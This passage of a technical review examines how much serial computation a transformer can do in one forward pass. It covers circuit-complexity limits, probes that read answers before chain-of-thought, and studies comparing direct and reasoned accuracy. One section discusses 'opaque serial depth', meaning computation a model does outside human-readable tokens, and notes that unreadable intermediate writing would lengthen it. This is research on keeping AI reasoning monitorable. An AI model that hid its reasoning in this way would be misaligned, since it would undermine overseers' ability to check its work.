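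The depth of a task also depends on the method. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one number remains, takes three rounds. The chained sum can also be shortened by substituting its equations into one another, which gives A = 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 and takes two rounds instead of three. But a model would have to discover this shortcut during training, and some tasks have no known shortcut that keeps the number of rounds from growing with the input.

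### How a fact comes out of the weights

Recalling a fact takes few steps because a layer can search a very large store all at once. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe the second part as a memory. In its simplest form it computes

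$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $k_i$ is a learned pattern (the key), $v_i$ is the content stored with it, and $f$ suppresses weak matches. The layer compares the hidden state with thousands of keys in parallel and adds up the contents of those that match. Storing more facts takes more keys, but not more steps.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where in the model this recall happens. They scrambled the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, in the model's input so that the model no longer produced the right fact about it. Then they restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the name often brought the fact back.

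*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages in recalling a fact. First, the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Information about which attribute to retrieve then reaches the prompt's final token, and attention in the later layers picks out that attribute.

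Merin's experiment with capital cities fits this account, since the answer usually depended on the early layers at the city's own token and not on those at the end of the prompt. The model went from a city to its country and then to the capital in one pass, even though the second lookup depends on the first. One pass can therefore do some serial work, as long as the chain is short and the model has stored the facts where it can use them.

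### What theory can exclude

Mathematicians describe limits on serial work using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine a few bits or many. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Because each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem for inputs of any length requires a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. In the three classes of problems below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with $n$ (like $n^2$ or $n^5$, not like $2^n$).

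| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem inside | A problem outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two numbers | Parity |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Parity, sorting, multiplication | Combining $n$ rearrangements of five objects, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows with $\log n$ | Combining $n$ rearrangements of five objects | |

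A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single step. A circuit can therefore compute parity by counting the ones and checking whether the count is even, which places parity in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer, the standard kind of language model, can compute in one pass lies in TC0. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the model stores each number with about $\log n$ bits of precision, where $n$ is the length of the input. Zhiyuan Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of bits is also fixed, everything the model can compute in one pass lies in the smaller class AC0.

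A few extra passes do not change this, because a constant number of stacked constant-depth circuits still has constant depth. The chain of thought has to grow with the input. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve problems that no single pass can, as did Merrill and Sabharwal in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024).

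This limit is proved for arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, because parity is known to be outside AC0. With $\log n$ bits, it depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

The standard test problem for the conjecture is the word problem of the group A5. The input is a sequence of $n$ rearrangements of five objects, each from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the task is to find the combined effect of applying them in order. Counting how often each rearrangement occurs is not enough, because the order matters. Repeatedly combining neighbours in pairs works, but takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. If circuits of some constant depth could solve the problem for every $n$, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

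### Has anyone proved the conjecture?

He and colleagues still listed TC0 ≠ NC1 as open in September 2026. AI systems have since solved several famous problems in complexity theory, but apparently not this one.

The results that sound most relevant address other questions. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which bound the size of circuits that add and multiply numbers. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the October proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. That proof shows that two classes are equal, but both contain NC1, so it does not separate NC1 from anything smaller.

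On 4 December, Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reported another result, which outside researchers had found in an AI-written paper on matrix multiplication. The result is a proof that the number of gates needed to check whether all items in a list are different grows faster than the list's length. Experts had sought a bound of this kind since the 1970s. But it limits the size of circuits, not their depth, and a shallow circuit can do this task by comparing all pairs at once.

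Work on the depth of threshold circuits is much further from the goal of separating TC0 from NC1. Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* that circuits with two layers of gates need nearly $n^3$ wires for a specially constructed problem. A separation would require proving that some problem in NC1 can't be solved by threshold circuits of any polynomial size and any constant depth.

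### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer*, avoided the conjecture by studying how much information a transformer can move between positions. Their task is sequential composition: the prompt describes several functions, and the model has to apply them in turn, each to the output of the last. They proved that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions in one pass if

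$$H \cdot d \cdot p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per value and $n$ the length of the prompt. They also proved that a chain of thought makes the task far easier.

The catch is in the exponent. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, worked out how long a prompt has to be before the theorem applies. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads of size 128 and uses 16 bits, so the left-hand side is 57,344. Solving for $n$ gives

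$$n \ge 57{,}344^{\,2^{4 \cdot 28}} \approx 10^{10^{34.4}}.$$

For the 32-billion-parameter version, which has 64 layers, the figure is about $10^{10^{77.8}}$. Even with $L = 1$, the same formula gives a prompt length of about $10^{76}$ tokens. The theorem proves that the bottleneck exists, but we can't use it to predict how a real model will do on a real prompt. Kurtulush uses it only to motivate measuring how accuracy without a chain of thought falls as problems need more steps.

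### Why a three-step sum is not excluded

The circuit results have a similar gap because they only describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. At any fixed input length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table.

The three-step sums of Kudo and colleagues each contain four digits and three plus or minus signs, so apart from the choice of letters there are at most $10^4 \times 2^3 = 80{,}000$ different problems. No theorem rules out a model answering all of them in one pass. If the answer can't be read from the model before the working starts, the reason must be what this model learned or when it does the calculation.

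### Why parity is hard

Parity is inside TC0, although it looks like the clearest case of a task that one pass cannot do. Qwen3-32B's direct answers are no better than guesses, and Xu and colleagues' probe found no sign of the answer until the model had counted the last digit. Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers cannot compute parity covers only a restricted form of attention, or needs extra assumptions about how smoothly the model's computations behave, so it is narrower than Kurtulush's claim that transformers provably cannot compute parity at any scale.

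He and colleagues have evidence that a model can learn to do a task of this kind in one pass. They trained small transformers from scratch, most of them with four layers, on word problems for several mathematical groups. The problem for the group $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 60. Parity is the same task with 2 in place of 60. The small models solved the $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ problem for inputs of 128 numbers without chain of thought.

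Much larger models failed at the same task. He and colleagues described it in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without a chain of thought, none of these models scored above 3% at any length from 4 to 16 rotations, where guessing gives 1.7%. They did just as badly on A5. A limit on depth cannot explain their failure on $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, because a shallow circuit for that task exists and a four-layer model can learn it. The A5 result agrees with the theory, as He and colleagues say, but it cannot show that the theory's limit caused these models to fail.

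Parity is hard to learn because a partial solution is no more accurate than guessing. If every digit is equally likely to count or not, a model that has correctly processed 40 of 41 digits still has a 50% chance of being right. Training improves a model in small steps, and here those steps don't increase accuracy until the solution is almost complete. *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a second reason. Changing any one digit changes the parity, and when a transformer computes such a sensitive function, small changes to its weights tend to break the computation. Training therefore tends to produce functions that depend on fewer digits.

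He and colleagues gave their models the correct running result at every position, which removes much of the first difficulty. A written count does something similar for a language model, since each update is an easy step. But such labels don't guarantee success. A shallow circuit also exists for another group, $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, yet the small models without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy on inputs of length 128. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counts and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities.

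### Ceilings for answering without a chain

For A5, by contrast, depth does seem to be the limit. He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr\,[\,C(x) = y(x)\,].$$

Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$, $y(x)$ is the correct answer, and $\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)$ is the set of TC0-type circuits with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The depth and size must be fixed in advance because otherwise the lookup table would raise every ceiling to 100%.

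A transformer that runs a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for such circuits, however it was trained. The same ceiling applies when filler replaces a model's finished chain of thought. If a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture holds, the ceiling for A5 on long inputs is barely above 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing.

The small models behaved as predicted. When their chain included the running result after each rearrangement, they solved every input up to length 128. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. When the chain included only every second result, every fourth, or fewer, none of the models did better than guessing, because each written step then required several operations in one pass, which the models had not learned to do.

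In the same experiments, He and colleagues measured how far into a long input a model without a chain of thought still computed the running result correctly, which shows how many steps one pass can learn to do in a favourable case.

| Layers | Rearrangements combined correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Each doubling of the layers multiplied the number by a little less than four. A layer can evidently do more than one step of the obvious method, probably by combining neighbouring items in parallel. These models were trained only on this task, so the numbers do not carry over to general language models. But the results do show that 28 or 64 layers would be ample for a three-step sum if a model used them for it.

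### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts a number on a particular model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through something a person can read. In an ordinary language model, every token counts as readable, so the measurement starts again with each token, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass.

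They measure depth by counting elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count operations that can happen at the same time as one step. Adding $m$ numbers takes $\log_2 m$ steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, from Google, a hidden state has 1,152 numbers. Multiplying each by a weight takes 1 step and adding up the products takes 11, for a total of 12. Most layers of this model have a depth of 169. The last column of the table shows the total depth divided by the number of layers.

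| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The larger models are deeper almost entirely because they have more layers. Prompt length has little effect on depth, since doubling it adds only 8 steps in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

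These numbers are much too large to be counts of reasoning steps, since a single step, such as adding two digits, may take several layers and hence many hundreds of elementary operations. They are also upper bounds, because a circuit with fewer steps might compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend them mainly for comparing architectures, which also requires care. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, because their automatic calculator gives 4,096 for one with about 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, their mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, compared with 48 for Gemma, which accounts for much of the difference.

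The measure also depends on whether people can understand the tokens. If a model wrote its intermediate results in a form nobody could interpret, the count would no longer restart at each token, and the opaque serial depth would grow with the length of the chain.

### What follows for early probes

A probe at the last token before the reasoning reads what one pass has computed. The probe is also a shallow computation, whether it is linear, nonlinear or pools many positions. Pass and probe together form a shallow circuit, so the probe's accuracy in predicting the correct answer cannot exceed the ceiling for such circuits. If the model's final answer is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases, the probe's accuracy in predicting that final answer is at most the ceiling plus $e$. On a task like A5 with long inputs, if a model reasons its way to the right answer, that answer should not be decodable at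 all before the reasoning. This limit does not apply to a fact that one pass can look up.

The last pass in the chain has to produce the answer, so by then a shallow computation must be enough to reach it. He and colleagues found signs that the answer comes within reach gradually when they cut short Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024 competition problems and forced it to answer. With a quarter, half and three quarters of the chain, it got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. The correct answer already appeared in the text it had written for 16%, 38% and 68% of them, so the model seems to have had little ability to give answers it had not yet written down.

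Although a low ceiling rules out accurate early readings, a high one does not guarantee them, because a model may not compute an answer early even when it can. In Kudo and colleagues' two-step sums, for example, the same model's answers were more readable early when it had less room to write.

Training rewards a good next token or a correct final answer, so it puts little pressure on a model to compute the answer early. A poor early reading can therefore mean that one pass cannot do the task, that the model never learned to do it in one pass, or that the model could do it in one pass but does the work later. To separate the last possibility from the other two, one has to make the model answer without writing out its reasoning and measure how often it is still right.

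## Where writing out reasoning raises accuracy

When a model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, one forward pass is enough to compute the answer, or a few if the answer takes several tokens. Researchers have compared direct and chain-of-thought answers on hundreds of datasets, mostly to find out when reasoning is worth the extra computation. The tasks that gain the most accuracy from reasoning are largely the ones whose answers researchers fail to read early with probes.

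Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, made the broadest comparison of accuracy with and without a chain of thought. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that had tested the same model on the same dataset both ways, which gave 1,218 comparisons. On average, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

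They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives averages over the models. "Soft reasoning" is their term for questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple commonsense inference.

| Kind of question | Example | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
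| Knowledge | MMLU | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Single models show the contrast more sharply. GPT-4o went from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K and from 87.3% to 86.5% on CommonsenseQA.

Some of the smaller gains are real. In the bottom three categories, 59 of the 182 pairings of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. MMLU and its harder extension MMLU-Pro account for 26 of these. Another 10 come from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, so some factual questions benefit from reasoning.

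### The equals sign on MMLU

MMLU includes both recall and calculation questions. Sprague and colleagues separated the two by checking whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which was the case for about a tenth of the questions.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a chain of thought raised accuracy on MMLU by 5.5 points, and questions with an equals sign contributed 2.9 of those points. Since these questions make up 9.6% of the test, accuracy on them rose by about 30 points (2.9 / 0.096), compared with about 3 points on the rest.

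Sprague and colleagues wrote that "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign. The 95% figure is the best known from this work, and Kurtulush repeats it without the "as much as". The share varies by model, from 10% in Llama 2 7B to 100% in Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. It is 94% in Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, where about two questions in five have an equals sign, the median share is 89%.

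An equals sign shows that there was a calculation, but not how many steps it had. A test of whether Boppana and colleagues' early readings depend on recall could still sort MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appears, which would be a finer division than sorting them by subject.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

A chain of thought on a word problem turns the story into a series of operations and carries them out. To find out which of these matters more, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, which was a short Python program for mathematics and a list of formal statements for logic. The model then either answered at once or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, ordinary software executed the plan.

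The table shows the percentage of problems Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. GSM8K-Hard uses the problems from GSM8K but replaces their numbers with larger ones. In ContextHub, the model is given some rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or neither.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (easier deductions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.1 | 4.4 | 23.0 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6 | 5.5 | 55.8 |
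| Plan, then written steps | 78.7 | 32.4 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.4 | 32.4 | 73.0 |
| Plan, then software | 80.3 | 57.9 | 84.2 |

The program for a GSM8K problem lists the operations in order but none of their results. The model answered no better with the program already written than without one, although running these programs in software gave the right answer 80% of the time. So the model had found the right operations for most of the problems but could not get from them to the answer without writing down the values in between.

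On ContextHub, a plan alone seems to help a great deal, though part of the improvement may come from correcting a bias towards one answer, since the direct score of 23% is below the 33% that guessing would give. In Llama 3.1 70B, a plan raised the direct score by only 3.5 points.

Accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 86% to 32% when the problems used larger numbers, which make each operation harder without adding more operations. Even when the model writes out its steps, it has to compute each result correctly in the few forward passes that produce it.

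### Direct accuracy falls as steps are added

Kurtulush compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, and publicly registered the hypotheses before collecting most of the data. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush had also expected reasoning to lower accuracy on MMLU, but it did not.

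Test sets differ in many ways besides the number of steps, so comparing problems within one set gives stronger evidence. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculator steps and the MATH problems by an estimate of steps based on the number of equations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, in percent.

| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
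| GSM8K, chain of thought | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, chain of thought | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Problems with more steps could also be harder in other ways, such as having more complicated wording. That should also lower accuracy with a chain of thought, but on MATH that accuracy fell by only 6 points, while direct accuracy fell by 30. On GSM8K, direct accuracy hardly changes up to three steps and then drops steeply, as one would expect if a single pass could handle two or three operations but not five. The GSM8K figures for the fewest and most steps are uncertain because only 48 problems have one step and only 14 have seven or more. The 7.1% for seven or more steps is one correct answer out of 14.

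The step counts include operations that don't depend on each other, so they can overstate a problem's serial depth. Kurtulush also reports a gradient for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, but the figures are inconsistent. The accuracies by depth imply that about 16% of the direct answers were right, while the reported overall accuracy is 62%.

The comparison between test sets has a different weakness. Kurtulush assigned each set to a type of problem from complexity theory and then had another model, Gemma 2 27B, label 964 questions one by one as a check. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

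$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The target was 0.7 and the result was 0.293. Much of the disagreement is harmless, because on ARC the two labels name different problems that are both shallow. The low agreement also does not affect the step counts within GSM8K and MATH, which don't use these labels. But it does show that "deep" and "shallow" are loose descriptions of whole test sets.

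Models may also have seen the test questions during training. They answered 82 to 95% of the ARC questions correctly without reasoning. If they had memorised some of those answers, reasoning could add little accuracy on those questions, however many steps they take to solve. An early probe would detect a memorised answer as easily as a recalled fact. Contamination could therefore make questions seem to need few steps, both because reasoning adds little accuracy and because the probe finds the answer early.

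Memorisation does not explain the large gains in mathematics. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems, and still found gains of 60 to 65 points. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy without written reasoning fell by 9.5 points, so this model may have memorised some GSM8K answers, but that would have made its original gain smaller.

### From accuracy to early decodability

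These results bear on probes through an argument with three premises:

1. When a model answers directly with a single token, the last hidden state contains the answer, because the output layer reads nothing else.
2. The model processes the question in the same way whether it is about to answer or about to reason.
3. The probe can read whatever the output layer can read.

If all three hold, then whenever the direct answer matches the final answer, a probe could read that answer before the reasoning starts.

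The first premise follows from how the network works, but the second is doubtful. In Kudo and colleagues' experiments, the same model's answers were easier to read early when the examples left it less room to write. The third premise can also fail. A failure of the second or third could explain why Xu and colleagues found that direct answers on QuALITY were good but confident early readings were rare.

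The argument depends on how often the direct and final answers agree, whereas these studies measure the gain in accuracy. The two are related. If one answer is right and the other wrong, they must differ, so

$$\text{agreement} \le 1 - |\text{gain}|.$$

Writing out its reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 68 points, so its direct answer can match its final answer on at most 32% of the problems. A probe that could read only the direct answer would therefore predict the final answer correctly on at most 32% of them. Early readings should be poor wherever reasoning raises accuracy this much.

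We can infer much less from a small gain. On ARC, Qwen2.5-7B had a gain of zero, but it got 39 questions right only with reasoning and 39 right only without it, so reasoning changed at least 78 of its 800 answers. The gain can also be small because reasoning fails. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, all 14 models scored between 18 and 28% on GPQA with or without reasoning, about what guessing would give. This is partly why gain and early decodability did not correspond closely across Cox and colleagues' four tasks.

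If a model cannot answer a question without first writing out its reasoning, a probe for the correct answer should also fail, unless the hidden state contains the answer and the model does not use it.

### Moving hidden states out of the reasoning

One way to look for such unused answers is to copy a hidden state from a run with reasoning into a run without it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), using GSM8K problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each problem once with a chain of thought and saved the hidden states. They then ran it again with an instruction to give only the answer, replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with one saved state from the same layer, and let the model continue generating.

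At least one saved state led to the correct answer on more than 99% of the problems, including many that the model had got wrong with a chain of thought. But testing a chain of about 170 tokens at 16 layers gives more than 2,700 attempts per problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.6% of the problems.

Accuracy depended more on what the model wrote after the transplant. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, hardly more than the 8.7% it scored with no transplant. Most of the successful transplants therefore seem to have worked by getting the model to reason in writing despite the instruction.

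Two other results support this reading. In Llama, states from verbs succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 19% for states from the results of calculations. States from the first quarter of the chain succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% for those from the last quarter. If the states carried the finished answer, those from results and from late in the chain should have worked best. The content of the states still matters, because when Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful ones with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

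Two of the three researchers extended the method to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They called a state "recovering" if transplanting it gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. For each question they averaged the two groups, to get $c^+$ and $c^-$, and combined them into a direction:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$ and let the model answer. The table gives results for ten of the tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

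| Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Single states that recover the answer | Accuracy after turning the state | Tokens written after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9 | 85 | 26 | 86 | 39 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 11 | 82 | 55 |
| Object counting | 41 | 80 | 23 | 89 | 11 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 16 | 45 | 8 | 56 | 51 |
| Logical deduction (seven objects) | 30 | 42 | 11 | 70 | 22 |
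| Web of lies (who tells the truth?) | 51 | 92 | 13 | 92 | 6 |
| Boolean expressions | 58 | 84 | 47 | 100 | 3 |
| StrategyQA | 64 | 75 | 19 | 87 | 9 |
| Sports understanding | 74 | 79 | 15 | 86 | 6 |
| Movie recommendation | 63 | 53 | 22 | 86 | 13 |

On most tasks, replacing one of the model's states during direct answering with a state from its written reasoning lowers accuracy. In both models, this transplant succeeds more often than direct answering only on GSM8K and multistep arithmetic. On these two tasks, the model writes out a short calculation after the transplant, so the answer still does not come from a single pass.

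Averaged over all 25 tasks, turning the model's internal state raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, and beat a chain of thought in both. The researchers conclude that for most questions some direction leads the model to the correct answer, and that a full chain of thought is not the shortest way to reach it.

The existence of such directions does not mean the model had found the answer, because the researchers used the correct answer to build them. For Boolean expressions, the answer is either true or false, and 47% of the states recover it, about what guessing would give. If the correct answer is "true", the recovering states are the ones that make the model output "true", and their average will point towards that output. The direction can then give 100% accuracy even if no state contained any information about the problem. The same could happen with the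 letters of a multiple-choice question.

Two further results fit this explanation. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and turned the state towards that average, accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answering. Training a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt did not improve accuracy either.

Neither study therefore shows that the answers to arithmetic problems are present but unused before the reasoning starts. The transplanted states also come from after the model has begun to write its reasoning. The closest evidence is from the first quarter of the GSM8K chains, where the model was right 9.1% of the time when it gave only an answer after the transplant. A more direct test would transplant the state from the last token before the reasoning, without using the correct answer to choose that state.

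## Whether task type, difficulty or the model sets the dividing line

Most of the recall questions whose answers probes can read early are also easy for the models tested. Early answers may therefore depend on how hard a question is for a particular model, and the difference between recall and calculation may matter only because recall is usually easier. Answers to the same MMLU questions become readable later in smaller models, which fits this explanation. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed fewer answers on easier addition problems, but those problems also had fewer numbers to add, so the result could be due to either difficulty or the number of steps.

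The rival account needs a measure of difficulty other than whether the model can answer directly, because under that measure hard questions lack an early answer almost by definition. How often the model is right after reasoning is a more informative measure. The chained sums are then a counterexample, since Qwen2.5-7B solved all of them but probes still could not read the final answers in advance.

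### Corrupting one step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) make the most detailed case that difficulty sets the dividing line. They had Gemma 2 9B answer questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and kept the questions it answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard they inserted a false statement, for example that a wrong option was clearly correct.

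A judging model sorted the 21,238 continuations into three groups. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Accuracy before corruption | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Jia and Mu call the last outcome "error propagation". Its rate rises as accuracy falls, as the difficulty account predicts. The rate was not higher on GSM8K than on MMLU, though it should have been if calculation always depended more on written steps than recall does.

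The split between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. When Jia and Mu varied the judge's instructions, the share of successful recoveries counted as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. The error propagation rate doesn't depend on those instructions, but the figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people re-labelled a sample by hand, and in 14 of the 35 sampled BIG-Bench Hard cases marked as error propagation, the model had given the right answer but the software had misread it. If the same share holds throughout, the true rate is about 25%, hardly more than on MMLU.

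### The matched design and the 98.8%

GSM8K was the easiest set and the only one corrupted by changing numbers, so the type of corruption could explain its low rate. To check, Jia and Mu inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task made up of bare arithmetic expressions. The table shows error propagation in percent.

| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
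|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

False statements had little effect on GSM8K either, so the kind of corruption does not explain the low rate. With either kind, the model followed more errors on the harder task. Both tasks are arithmetic, though, so the comparison measures the effect of difficulty only in calculation, not in recall.

Jia and Mu then fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 continuations, predicting error propagation from the kind of corruption and the difficulty of the task. They measured each predictor's contribution by how much it reduced the deviance, $-2\ln L$, where $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed outcomes. The kind of corruption reduced it by 29.4, difficulty by 3,567.0, and the interaction between the two by 13.8. Difficulty's share is therefore

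$$\frac{3{,}567.0}{29.4+3{,}567.0+13.8} = 98.8\%.$$

This is a share of the deviance that the regression's three terms explain together, which is only about 11% of the total. The total, estimated from the published rates, is roughly 32,000 before adding any predictor.

A bigger problem is that "difficulty" here is a ranking of test sets: GSM8K, then MMLU, then most of BIG-Bench Hard, then multistep arithmetic. Any other difference between the sets, including whether they test recall or calculation, is counted as difficulty. The 98.8% therefore shows that the choice of test set explains far more than the kind of corruption does, but it doesn't show whether difficulty matters more than task type.

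Even the kind of corruption can matter a lot in some subjects. On abstract algebra, college mathematics and formal logic, false statements propagated in 41 to 52% of cases, while changed numbers propagated in no more than 19%. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers did much more damage than false statements. Because these effects run in opposite directions, they partly cancel in a regression over all the tasks.

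### Comparing MMLU subjects

Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because every subject has four options and was tested with the same false statements. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

| Subject | Accuracy (%) | Error propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93 | 7.5 |
| High-school biology | 88 | 13.9 |
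| Anatomy | 70 | 25.0 |
| High-school chemistry | 69 | 30.6 |
| Conceptual physics | 68 | 27.0 |
| High-school physics | 67 | 35.2 |
| Formal logic | 48 | 40.7 |
| College mathematics | 36 | 52.2 |

Across the 16 subjects with both figures listed, the correlation between accuracy and error propagation is about −0.96. But the subjects with the lowest accuracy are mostly mathematical and those with the highest mostly test memory, so the correlation alone cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of task type.

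The four subjects with accuracies of 67 to 70% allow a rough comparison at equal difficulty. The rates are 25 and 27% for anatomy and conceptual physics, which need little calculation, and 31 and 35% for high-school chemistry and physics, which need more. Task type may therefore change the rate by about seven points at equal accuracy. Difficulty matters much more by this measure, since the rates for psychology and college mathematics differ by 45 points.

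Global facts, a recall subject, has the highest rate of all. This also appears to support the difficulty account, though the rate is based on 54 continuations. One question can supply up to 15 of them, so they may come from as few as four questions.

Lucky guesses probably account for some of the trend. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, an accuracy of 36% means that it knows about 15% of the answers and that 59% of its correct answers are guesses. At 93% accuracy, fewer than 3% of its correct answers are guesses. A confident false statement should easily change a guess, even if the uncorrupted reasoning had no effect on the answer.

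### Why an ignored error does not reveal an early answer

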